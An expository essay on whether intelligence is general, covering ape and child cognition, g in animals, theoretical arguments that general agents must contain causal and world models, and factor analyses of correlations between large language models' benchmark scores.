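The children did far better than the apes on the social tasks, but on the physical tasks they beat only the orangutans. If humans were more intelligent in every way from early childhood, the children should have done better on both. Frans de Waal and others pointed out in 2008 that the apes had to learn from and communicate with a member of another species, while the children dealt with their own. This difference affects the social scores most, so the children's tie with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks is the more reliable result. That tie applies only to toddlers, who would soon have overtaken the chimpanzees.

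### g in other species

Herrmann and colleagues later looked for a general factor in the children's and chimpanzees' scores and found several separate factors in both groups. Other researchers have found signs of g in animals. In 2003, for example, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because with five tasks the first principal component would account for 20 per cent of the variance even if none of the tasks correlated. If each pair correlated at 0.18, it would account for 34 per cent. A 2020 review of animal studies by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18, which is much weaker than in people.

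Other studies compare whole species instead of individuals. Simon Reader and colleagues searched about 4,000 papers for reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance. This bears more directly on why some minds can do a wider range of things than others, but it is not g in the usual sense, because a correlation between species doesn't show whether a chimpanzee that is good at using tools is also good at learning from others.

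A species can have a g factor without having general intelligence, if that means the ability to master unfamiliar domains. Mice differ in health, anxiety and willingness to explore, and any of these could make a mouse better or worse at all five tasks. Scores on the tasks would then correlate even if no mouse could apply what it learned in one maze to anything except another maze. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that any mouse could do something other mice couldn't.

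### Culture or a new mechanism

Herrmann and colleagues explained their results by proposing that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people. In their view, children use these skills to learn what others in their culture already know, and only later far outperform apes in other domains. Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would develop cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes.

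On this view, human thought is general largely because knowledge accumulates. No individual could invent farming, arithmetic and sailing, but a child can learn all three. Even intelligent adults can be helpless if they have not learned what earlier generations worked out. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the local Yandruwandha people knew how to find and prepare food.

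A 2012 experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues suggests why knowledge builds up in humans. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and young children a puzzle box with three stages, each leading to a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied each other and shared rewards, which the animals rarely or never did.

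Penn and colleagues object that culture and language can't be the whole explanation, because only humans can absorb them. Some apes have lived with people and learned symbols for decades without mastering grammar. People also don't always need to learn a language from others to think like humans. Deaf children with no sign language around them invent gestures with a grammatical structure, which suggests that human brains contribute something other apes' brains don't.

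An inborn ability to relate things may not be enough by itself. Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, propose that this ability and a system of symbols strengthen each other. A child who can compare pairs learns the word "same" more easily, and having the word makes sameness easier to notice elsewhere. The results from the four-year-olds who used relational words fit this idea. So do the rising scores on matrix tests, if Fox and Mitchum are right that people have learned to look for abstract roles.

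Culture probably accounts for most of the range of what people can do today, since physics and skyscrapers appeared long after modern human brains. It explains less well why only humans built up so much knowledge. A better ability to learn from others would also be a new cognitive mechanism, so the disagreement is about which mechanism changed. Dean's experiment suggests it was social learning, while the baboons' difficulty in transferring "same" suggests it was relational reasoning. Both could have changed, because a child copying a solution with different materials has to see which new object fills the role of the old one.

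## Theoretical arguments about what a general agent must contain

Comparisons with apes and toddlers can suggest what makes human thought general, but they can't show that every general mind needs the same thing, because a machine might manage without it. Some researchers have therefore tried to work out what any general agent must contain, whatever it is made of and however it came about.

### An argument from universality

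Thane Ruthenis treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and starts from an analogy with *Turing-completeness*. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, and so can imitate every other computing system. Ordinary programming languages have this property and a simple pocket calculator doesn't, and no system has it only to a degree.

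Ruthenis argues that people are universal in a similar way, because they can imagine and model any mathematical object. They can also chunk several objects into a new one that follows its own rules. A chess player treats a series of moves as a strategy, and an economist treats a mass of traders as a market. If mathematics can describe everything, people should in principle be able to understand everything. They may run out of working memory, but Ruthenis considers this a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can ease.

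Ruthenis then argues that every agent would need this ability. An agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete copy of that world and has to rely on simplified descriptions. Particles, cells and governments have to be described in very different ways. Since an agent can't know which kind of description it will need next, Ruthenis concludes that it has to be able to construct any kind.

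A general agent must also be able to plan with the representations it constructs. An animal that tries a new fruit learns from the taste what the fruit is and, at the same time, whether it is good to eat. Ruthenis contrasts this with someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, is told the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. This person could work out without any practice that the centre square is a good choice, and should win easily. On this view, general intelligence is a planning procedure that works on any representation the mind can construct. It is all or nothing because the ability to construct any representation is too.

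This is an ambitious version of the variable account because the placeholder in the planning procedure can take a whole model of a new domain as its value, rather than only a shape or a direction as in a matrix problem.

### Replies to the argument

Being able to carry out any computation is a much weaker ability than being able to understand anything. A clerk with a pencil can work through a program one instruction at a time without knowing what it is for. Turing-completeness also strictly requires unlimited memory, which no brain or computer has. One commenter on the essay added that people can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program in their heads. Halford and colleagues found that people can relate only about four variables at once. If so, and if people lose detail whenever they group variables into chunks, then quantitative limits may determine which problems they can solve.

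Turing-completeness is also very easy to achieve. Another commenter gave the example of Rule 110, a Turing-complete system in which each cell in a row turns on or off according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. General-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades without becoming generally intelligent. Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that these systems lack the planning procedure.

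The commenter answered with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It therefore has both of Ruthenis's ingredients. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have built approximations, and the commenter pointed out that these brought much smaller gains than other changes to AI systems. Ruthenis could reply that an approximation is no longer universal. Even so, the history of AIXI suggests that universal planning is easy to define and that most of the difficulty lies elsewhere.

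Mathematics also limits what a universal planner could achieve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Planning in an arbitrary model raises the same problem, because the planner may need to know whether the model will ever reach the goal. So even a planner that accepts every possible representation can't succeed with all of them. How often it succeeds depends on what shortcuts it has for the kind of model it is given, and some planners can have more shortcuts than others.

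The same commenter attributed the human advantage to concepts accumulated through language and culture. Ruthenis replied that culture itself depends on the prior all-or-nothing ability, much as Penn and colleagues told Tomasello that culture depends on a prior ability. Some ability probably did change first, but the change need not have crossed a sharp threshold. A modest improvement in memory or imitation might have been enough for knowledge to start building up.

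Ruthenis also concedes that general thought needs a great deal of content to work on. Otherwise, Ruthenis would have expected researchers to succeed last century, when they wrote the rules of AI programs by hand. This need for content makes it harder to tell whether a system fails because it lacks a procedure or because it lacks content.

Some critics accept part of the threshold argument. One agreed that universality is all or nothing, but expected the abilities behind it to improve smoothly, so that not much would change at the moment a system crossed the line. Another compared intelligence to a geometric series. Suppose each new idea leads to r further ideas on average. One idea then produces a total, including itself, of

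1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8 and 10 if r is 0.9, and it has no limit if r is 1. That makes 1 a real threshold, but a mind at 0.9 is already far more productive than one at 0.5, and putting both in the same category would be misleading.

Ruthenis argues for a threshold on the grounds that people seem able to understand whatever they study. If there were no threshold, we might see an octopus do something useful and be unable to understand how it worked. But people once found most of nature incomprehensible, and it took centuries of shared effort to change this. We might also fail to notice the things we can't understand.

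The theory is hard to test by observing behaviour, because Ruthenis allows that a general component could at first be too weak to affect behaviour much. A system with such a component would look the same as one that only had a huge stock of ready-made solutions, and Ruthenis placed the language models of 2023 in the second group. The argument gives a good reason to expect a general mind to construct new representations and plan with them, but a much weaker reason to think that this ability is all-or-nothing.

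### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, divides questions about the world into three levels. *Seeing* means asking what one fact reveals about another, as when a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. *Doing* means asking what an intervention would achieve, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. *Imagining* means asking what would have happened otherwise, as when someone whose headache has gone wonders whether it would have gone without the aspirin. The first two examples appear in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026).

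For seeing, researchers write P(y | x), the probability of y when one observes x. For doing, they write P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody makes x happen. The two can differ even if one knows everything there is to observe. Suppose a record of 100 nights shows whether a dog barked and whether a neighbour's light came on, but not which happened first:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
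| Dog barks | 28 nights | 12 nights |
| Dog quiet | 12 nights | 48 nights |

Two causal models predict exactly the numbers in the table. In the first model, the barking affects the light. The dog barks on 40 per cent of nights, and the neighbour, whom it often wakes, turns on the light on 70 per cent of those nights and 20 per cent of the others. In the second, the light affects the dog. The light is turned on during 40 per cent of nights, and the dog barks on 70 per cent of those nights and 20 per cent of the others. Recording another thousand nights in the same way wouldn't help to choose between the models, because both predict the same results.

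Now suppose the owner gives the dog a bone that keeps it quiet all night. If barking affects the light, the light will come on only 20 per cent of the time. If instead the light affects the dog, silencing the dog won't change what the neighbour does, and the light will still come on 40 per cent of the time.

Experiments don't settle every question at the third level either. For example, a trial might find that half of the patients given a pill recover, and so do half of those not given it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would otherwise stay ill and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

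Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that such examples are the rule. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that knowledge at one level almost never determines all the answers at a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates this formally by saying that a higher level *collapses* to a lower one, for a given causal model, if every model that matches that model at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. The models for which this happens have measure zero. Roughly, if someone picked a causal model at random from a smooth range of possibilities, the chance of a collapse would be zero, just as a random point on a line has no chance of being exactly halfway along.

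Collapses are still possible in special cases. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that observations alone never determine the results of all interventions, but that experiments determine what would have happened otherwise if the model is deterministic. If the pill cured every patient and nobody recovered without it, we would know how each patient would have fared under the other treatment. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calculates, for a small, deterministic version of the problem, how far beyond the observations one has to go to distinguish models that predict the same observations.

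A mind that only watched the world therefore could not learn what causes what without making assumptions. People assume, for example, that causes come before their effects, and they also run experiments or read about other people's. Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations, and he has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning.

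That conclusion needs a further premise, because the hierarchy theorem is about answering causal questions, and an agent might never have to answer one. It might cope with new situations with habits or rules of thumb that happen to work. To rule this out, one would have to show that competent behaviour itself requires causal knowledge.

### Coping with a changed environment

The *good regulator theorem*, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, was an early attempt to show what a controller must contain. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem only shows that some ideal controller's response is a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet this description without containing a model of the system, so the theorem doesn't prove that a good controller must contain one,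 though people often cite it as proof of this.

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove a more informative result. They describe an environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision, and gets a payoff that depends on both the decision and the environment. They assume that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it. They also assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Weather forecasting fits this assumption because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but driving doesn't fit because steering changes the car's position.

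Somebody then changes the environment. They might fix a variable's value, shift it by a set amount, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change or mixture of changes to expect, but has no chance to practise. Its *regret* is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. To count as robust, the agent must keep its regret below some limit δ after every such change to any variable.

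Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, the decisions of an agent with zero regret reveal the complete causal diagram, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missed. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret small.

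The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether the neighbour's light will come on. With probability q somebody will keep the dog quiet, and otherwise somebody will switch the light on. Let p be the chance that the light comes on when the dog is kept quiet, which is what we want to find out. The overall chance that the light comes on is

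qp + (1 − q)

An ideal agent predicts "on" if this is more than a half and "off" if it is less, so its prediction switches at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If barking affects the light, p is 0.2 and the agent switches at 0.625. If the light affects the dog, p is 0.4 and the agent switches at 0.833. An observer who tries different values of q can therefore work out p from the agent's predictions alone. Repeating the test while somebody makes the dog bark would show whether barking affects the light. To find out whether the light affects the dog, the observer would need an agent whose payoff also depends on barking.

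Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see who gets better. To decide well from the start, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need equally good causal knowledge.

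The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. An agent that responds well to every intervention has in effect answered many questions at the level of doing, so it would be strange if it had no causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that the agent's ideal decisions belong to this level. They also show that these decisions determine everything else at the level, including causal links between variables the agent never observes. So an agent could not be robust to every change through habits that contain no causal knowledge.

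No real agent is likely to be that robust, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal models. A doctor, for example, might manage well on most wards with an incomplete understanding of disease. Richens and Everitt also expect the theorem to hold for agents whose decisions affect the environment, but they did not prove this.

Together with the hierarchy theorem, their result also limits what training can achieve. If an agent can learn only from the record of barking and lights, no learning method can ensure that it will predict well when the dog has a bone. It would need either different data or a correct assumption about which way the influence runs. So their result implies that an AI system can't become fully robust without a causal model, but not that rewarding the system for good performance will give it one.

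### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent needs to know to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could respond to the world directly instead of representing it. Many later AI systems learned what to do without their designers building in a world model. Richens and colleagues asked whether this approach could ever produce a general agent.

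The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. It chooses between at least two actions, each of which leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. It can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, may have to repair a machine in several steps or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The number of items in the longest list is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent has to satisfy

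P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the permitted failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The only other requirement is that its choices can't be random. It doesn't matter how the agent learned or whether it has consistent preferences.

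The theorem is that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. For an action that has a particular result with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, n is 201 and δ is 0.1, the estimate will be within 0.05 of the truth. An agent reveals a more accurate model if it is more reliable or can pursue longer goals.

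An investigator can recover the model by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability 0.3. The investigator offers it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button first, in which case the door must open at most k times in 100 pulls of the lever, or a blue button, in which case the door must open more than k times. Each pull adds two steps to the goal, returning to the lever and getting a certain result, so 100 pulls and a button press make a goal of depth 201.

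The button shows which result the robot is betting on. If k is 0, it should press blue, because the door is almost certain to open at least once. If k is 100, it should press red. As the investigator raises k, an ideal robot switches from blue to red at 30, the median number of openings. The investigator then estimates the probability as (30 − ½)/100, or 0.295.

A much worse robot would give nearly as good an estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot only has to succeed half as often as the best possible robot, so it can press the wrong button when the two options have fairly similar chances of success. But it still has to switch somewhere between 28 and 32, which gives an estimate between 0.275 and 0.315. The investigator can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, without looking inside the robot.

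The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals they can reach in one step. To open a door with one pull, a robot needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about how large any probability is. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good whatever the probabilities were.

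An agent can be competent at a single goal without containing a full model of its environment. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a simple policy for one goal specifies one action for each state, which takes at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits of information. That is far too little to describe the environment's 100 combinations of state and action, each of which has its own set of probabilities for the next state.

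Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on randomly generated environments of this size. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. With goals that involved up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. With up to 600 repetitions, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Longer goals reduced the error very little, presumably because the procedure had already extracted nearly everything the agents had learned.

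The procedure worked even though all of these agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's requirements. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are often good at most tasks of some kind and hopeless at a few. But the agents in the experiment had been built to learn a world model and plan with it, so the tests show only that the procedure can recover a model that already exists. The proof is the paper's only support for the claim that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

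### Containing a model and using one

The investigator could recover the probability of 0.295 just as easily from a robot that could not predict anything but carried an enormous table listing the right button for every goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that one can view any policy as implicitly containing a model, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the agent has a model it can consult.

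A complete table for the real world would be impossibly large, so a general agent of reasonable size would have to compute its choices, and a world model would be an efficient way to do that. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how much memory the agent has, which the theorem leaves out. Researchers would have to study a particular agent's internal workings to find out whether it uses a model.

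The theorem has nevertheless influenced how people design AI systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and develops a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in. Richens and colleagues also think the theorem favours building world models explicitly, since no general agent can avoid learning one. But it could also support leaving world models out of the design, because agents trained to be sufficiently capable would learn them anyway.

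Some of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in ordinary life. People see only a small part of their surroundings, and they can't always return to an earlier state, such as after a fatal mistake. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

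An agent can also meet the requirements without knowing about an unlikely but important result. If the lever had one chance in a thousand of starting a fire, 100 pulls would usually start none, so the robot could do very well at its goals without knowing about the danger. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn about very unlikely results.

The two theorems also require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that pursues many goals has to know what its own actions lead to, which is knowledge at the level of doing. It doesn't need to know how two things that change together affect each other. Suppose a robot's action tends to be followed by a dog barking and a neighbour's light coming on. The robot can plan well without knowing whether the barking made the neighbour turn on the light or the light made the dog bark. It would need to know this if somebody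 silenced the dog. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Neither theorem requires an agent to know what would have happened otherwise.

Both theorems fit better with degrees of generality than with a sharp threshold. As an agent's regret falls or its goals get longer, the guaranteed accuracy of its model improves gradually. The main break is between agents that look only one step ahead and agents that pursue goals in several steps, and many animals are already in the second group. Richens and colleagues suggest that the need to navigate without fatal mistakes could explain why humans acquired world models and the abilities that depend on them, without any special role for social life. But chimpanzees and crows have to navigate too, so this need can't explain why humans have abilities that those animals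 lack.

"General" also has a narrow meaning in these proofs. A robot that could achieve any goal in one warehouse would count as general under the second theorem even if it could do nothing anywhere else. The first theorem covers many altered versions of an environment, but Richens and Everitt exclude changes that introduce new variables. Neither proof therefore covers the case that Ruthenis considers central, in which an agent has to construct new concepts because its existing ones don't describe something it meets.

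## Correlations between AI models' benchmark scores

The theorems are about idealised agents. For real AI systems, the most plentiful evidence is their scores on benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions or programming problems. Developers and outside testers run many models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can analyse the results as psychologists analyse test scores, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The calculations are the same, so a general factor must appear if all the correlations between benchmarks are positive.

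Nearly all the models in these studies are *large language models*, programs that learn to produce text by predicting huge amounts of it. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts.

### The first studies

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. After Ilić dropped the subtests on which too many models scored close to chance, 22 remained, and a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. A single factor also accounted for 85 per cent among 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten language tests. But 19 of the 22 subtests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so they were far more alike than tests of vocabulary and mental rotation are.

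In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors instead of one. They analysed 29 models' scores on 27 varied tasks, which correlated at 0.56 on average. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, predicting text, and reasoning, which accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance. Models trained further to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. However, the three-factor model fitted poorly, and 29 language models are a very small sample for a factor analysis of 27 tasks.

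*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a larger, more carefully chosen sample of models. It kept the 591 most distinct of 3,862, many of which were slightly altered copies of others. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. The correlations are stronger partly because a benchmark with hundreds of questions has less random error than a test short enough for a person to finish. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, with none of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

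Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests under four broad abilities from the CHC model, but this grouping did not fit the language models' scores. They had classed HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, as a test of fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a test of reading comprehension and at only 0.45 with one of quantitative reasoning. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Gignac had argued elsewhere that "achievement" may be the better term, because an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it, and a language model may have met similar questions in training.

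### One large dimension and a small second one

Studies of more recent models still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the broadest collection of scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although only 23 per cent of the possible scores were available. All 133 benchmarks loaded in the same direction on the first component, which ranked the models from small or old ones to the leading models of early 2026. A second component separated coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. In subsets with no missing scores, the two components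 together accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos credit the 85 per cent figure to Ilić and Gignac, but it comes from Ilić's earlier study.)

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a similar second component. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. The first component accounted for about half the variance in the underlying data. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Compared with random data, this component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding and on models that act for their users.

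Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, because each depends on which models and benchmarks were included and on how the researchers handled missing scores. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated missing scores from those of the most similar models. On tasks that take many steps, a score may also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and passes it the results. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one component accounted for 74 per cent of the variance among eight models that all used the same harness. When the harness also varied, a second dimension accounted for more of the variance, which the paper attributes to the harness.

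*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports another general factor, which accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance among 83 models across six creative domains, and 76.8 per cent after controlling for fluid reasoning. The paper concludes that this factor is distinct from fluid reasoning. That may be right, but controlling for fluid reasoning would not remove everything else the scores have in common, such as the effects of newer training methods.

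### How a shared trend produces correlations

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can produce a positive manifold, even if the abilities have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that four companies each release a model every year, and testers score it on coding and then on law:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
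| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation between coding and law scores is zero, because half of the models that are good at coding are good at law, and so are half of those that are poor at coding. But the yearly averages rise from 30 to 50 to 70 on both tests. The variance of these averages is 267, and the variance within each year is 100. The correlation across all 12 models is therefore 267/367, or 0.73, the same as the average in Ilić and Gignac's data. With five benchmarks like these, the first component would account for 78 per cent of the variance. Yet the companies might have raised the coding scores by buying programming exercises and the law scores by buying court judgments, with neither purchase raising scores on the other test.

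Psychologists face the same problem with children. In a group aged 3 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with how far a child can throw a ball, because both improve with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) made a similar adjustment for AI models. Krakauer took the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71.

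Progress over time therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, at least for these 19 models. Model size could also contribute, because companies release large and small models at the same time, and a large one will usually do better on every benchmark. If the rows of the table were three sizes of model instead of three years, the correlation would still be 0.73.

### Model size

Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the general factor. The two correlated at 0.48 in Ilić's study and 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, with a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor rose steadily with size. Of the separate factors, only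 the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also clearly rose with size. Larger models' advantage on two benchmarks of difficult reasoning came almost entirely through the general factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. (*Construct validity* is how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure.) Psychologists' factor models contain only abilities and test scores, which is reasonable for people, whose performance doesn't follow from a known quantity like the number of parameters. Computer scientists have long used *scaling laws* to predict a model's performance from its size, but these don't account for measurement error in the benchmarks. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences several abilities, and the abilities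 influence the scores, which also contain error.

Kearns fitted this model to scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model, even with a penalty for complexity, and no longer had a dominant factor. It also predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. This is good evidence that researchers should include the AI models' size when identifying particular abilities.

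Size probably explains only part of the correlations. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average loading on the general factor was 0.81, so two typical tests should correlate at about 0.66. If size affects both tests only through the general factor, controlling for it would lower that correlation to about 0.57. The relationship with size is actually curved, and allowing for that would lower the correlation slightly further, but most of it would remain. Models of the same size also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and either could affect many benchmarks at once.

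Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't show what size does inside a model. Extra parameters might strengthen one process that every task uses, or they might make room for more separate skills, which resembles Thomson's sampling model. Either change would make larger models better at everything.

### A sample that developers design

Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of original models. Psychologists can usually treat the adults they test as independent samples from a population, but leaderboard entries are more like members of a few large families. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the largest families the most influence over which factors appear.

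Hardy and colleagues also found that the contributor, roughly whoever submitted a model, accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 4 per cent for the model's architecture and 2 per cent for its type of later training. They attribute the contributor's influence to things the leaderboard did not record, such as training data and methods. When they took such influences into account and ranked the models by the general factor instead of by published scores, only one of the models in the top 1 per cent stayed there, although about 90 per cent of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth.

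Parents and schools affect people's test scores, but nobody designs a person to do well on a particular set of tests. AI developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at, and can collect training data to suit them. Epoch AI imagines two worlds that would produce similar correlations between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so developers can only improve the model by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. The coding and law example describes a contingent world on a small scale.

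Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The comparison also fits a mixture of the two worlds, in which a shared ability improves all skills somewhat and special training improves particular skills further.

There are hints that special training can also make models worse at some tasks. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models trained for conversation did much better on the part of the score specific to following instructions, but worse on the part specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. Since developers chose which models to train this way, the differences may have other causes. Training copies of one model on different tasks and seeing which other scores change would be more convincing. Psychologists can rarely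 run such an experiment on people, but AI researchers can whenever they can afford the training.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers stopped following a single recipe. The evidence is the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short computer programs:

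| Release period | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension that separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that rely on broad recall.

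Four models are far too few to show this. In so small a sample, the first component would account for roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the 64 per cent is almost no evidence of whether the general factor weakened. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second dimension, and no second factor passed a comparison with random data in any of the periods and samples large enough to test.

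A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. In this comparison, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, which Krakauer attributes to models becoming more specialised. However, average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent over the same period, and scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum. When nearly every model gets nearly every question right, the differences between models are small and depend more on chance, so correlations fall even if the models are no more specialised than before. Range restriction has a similar effect in studies of job performance.

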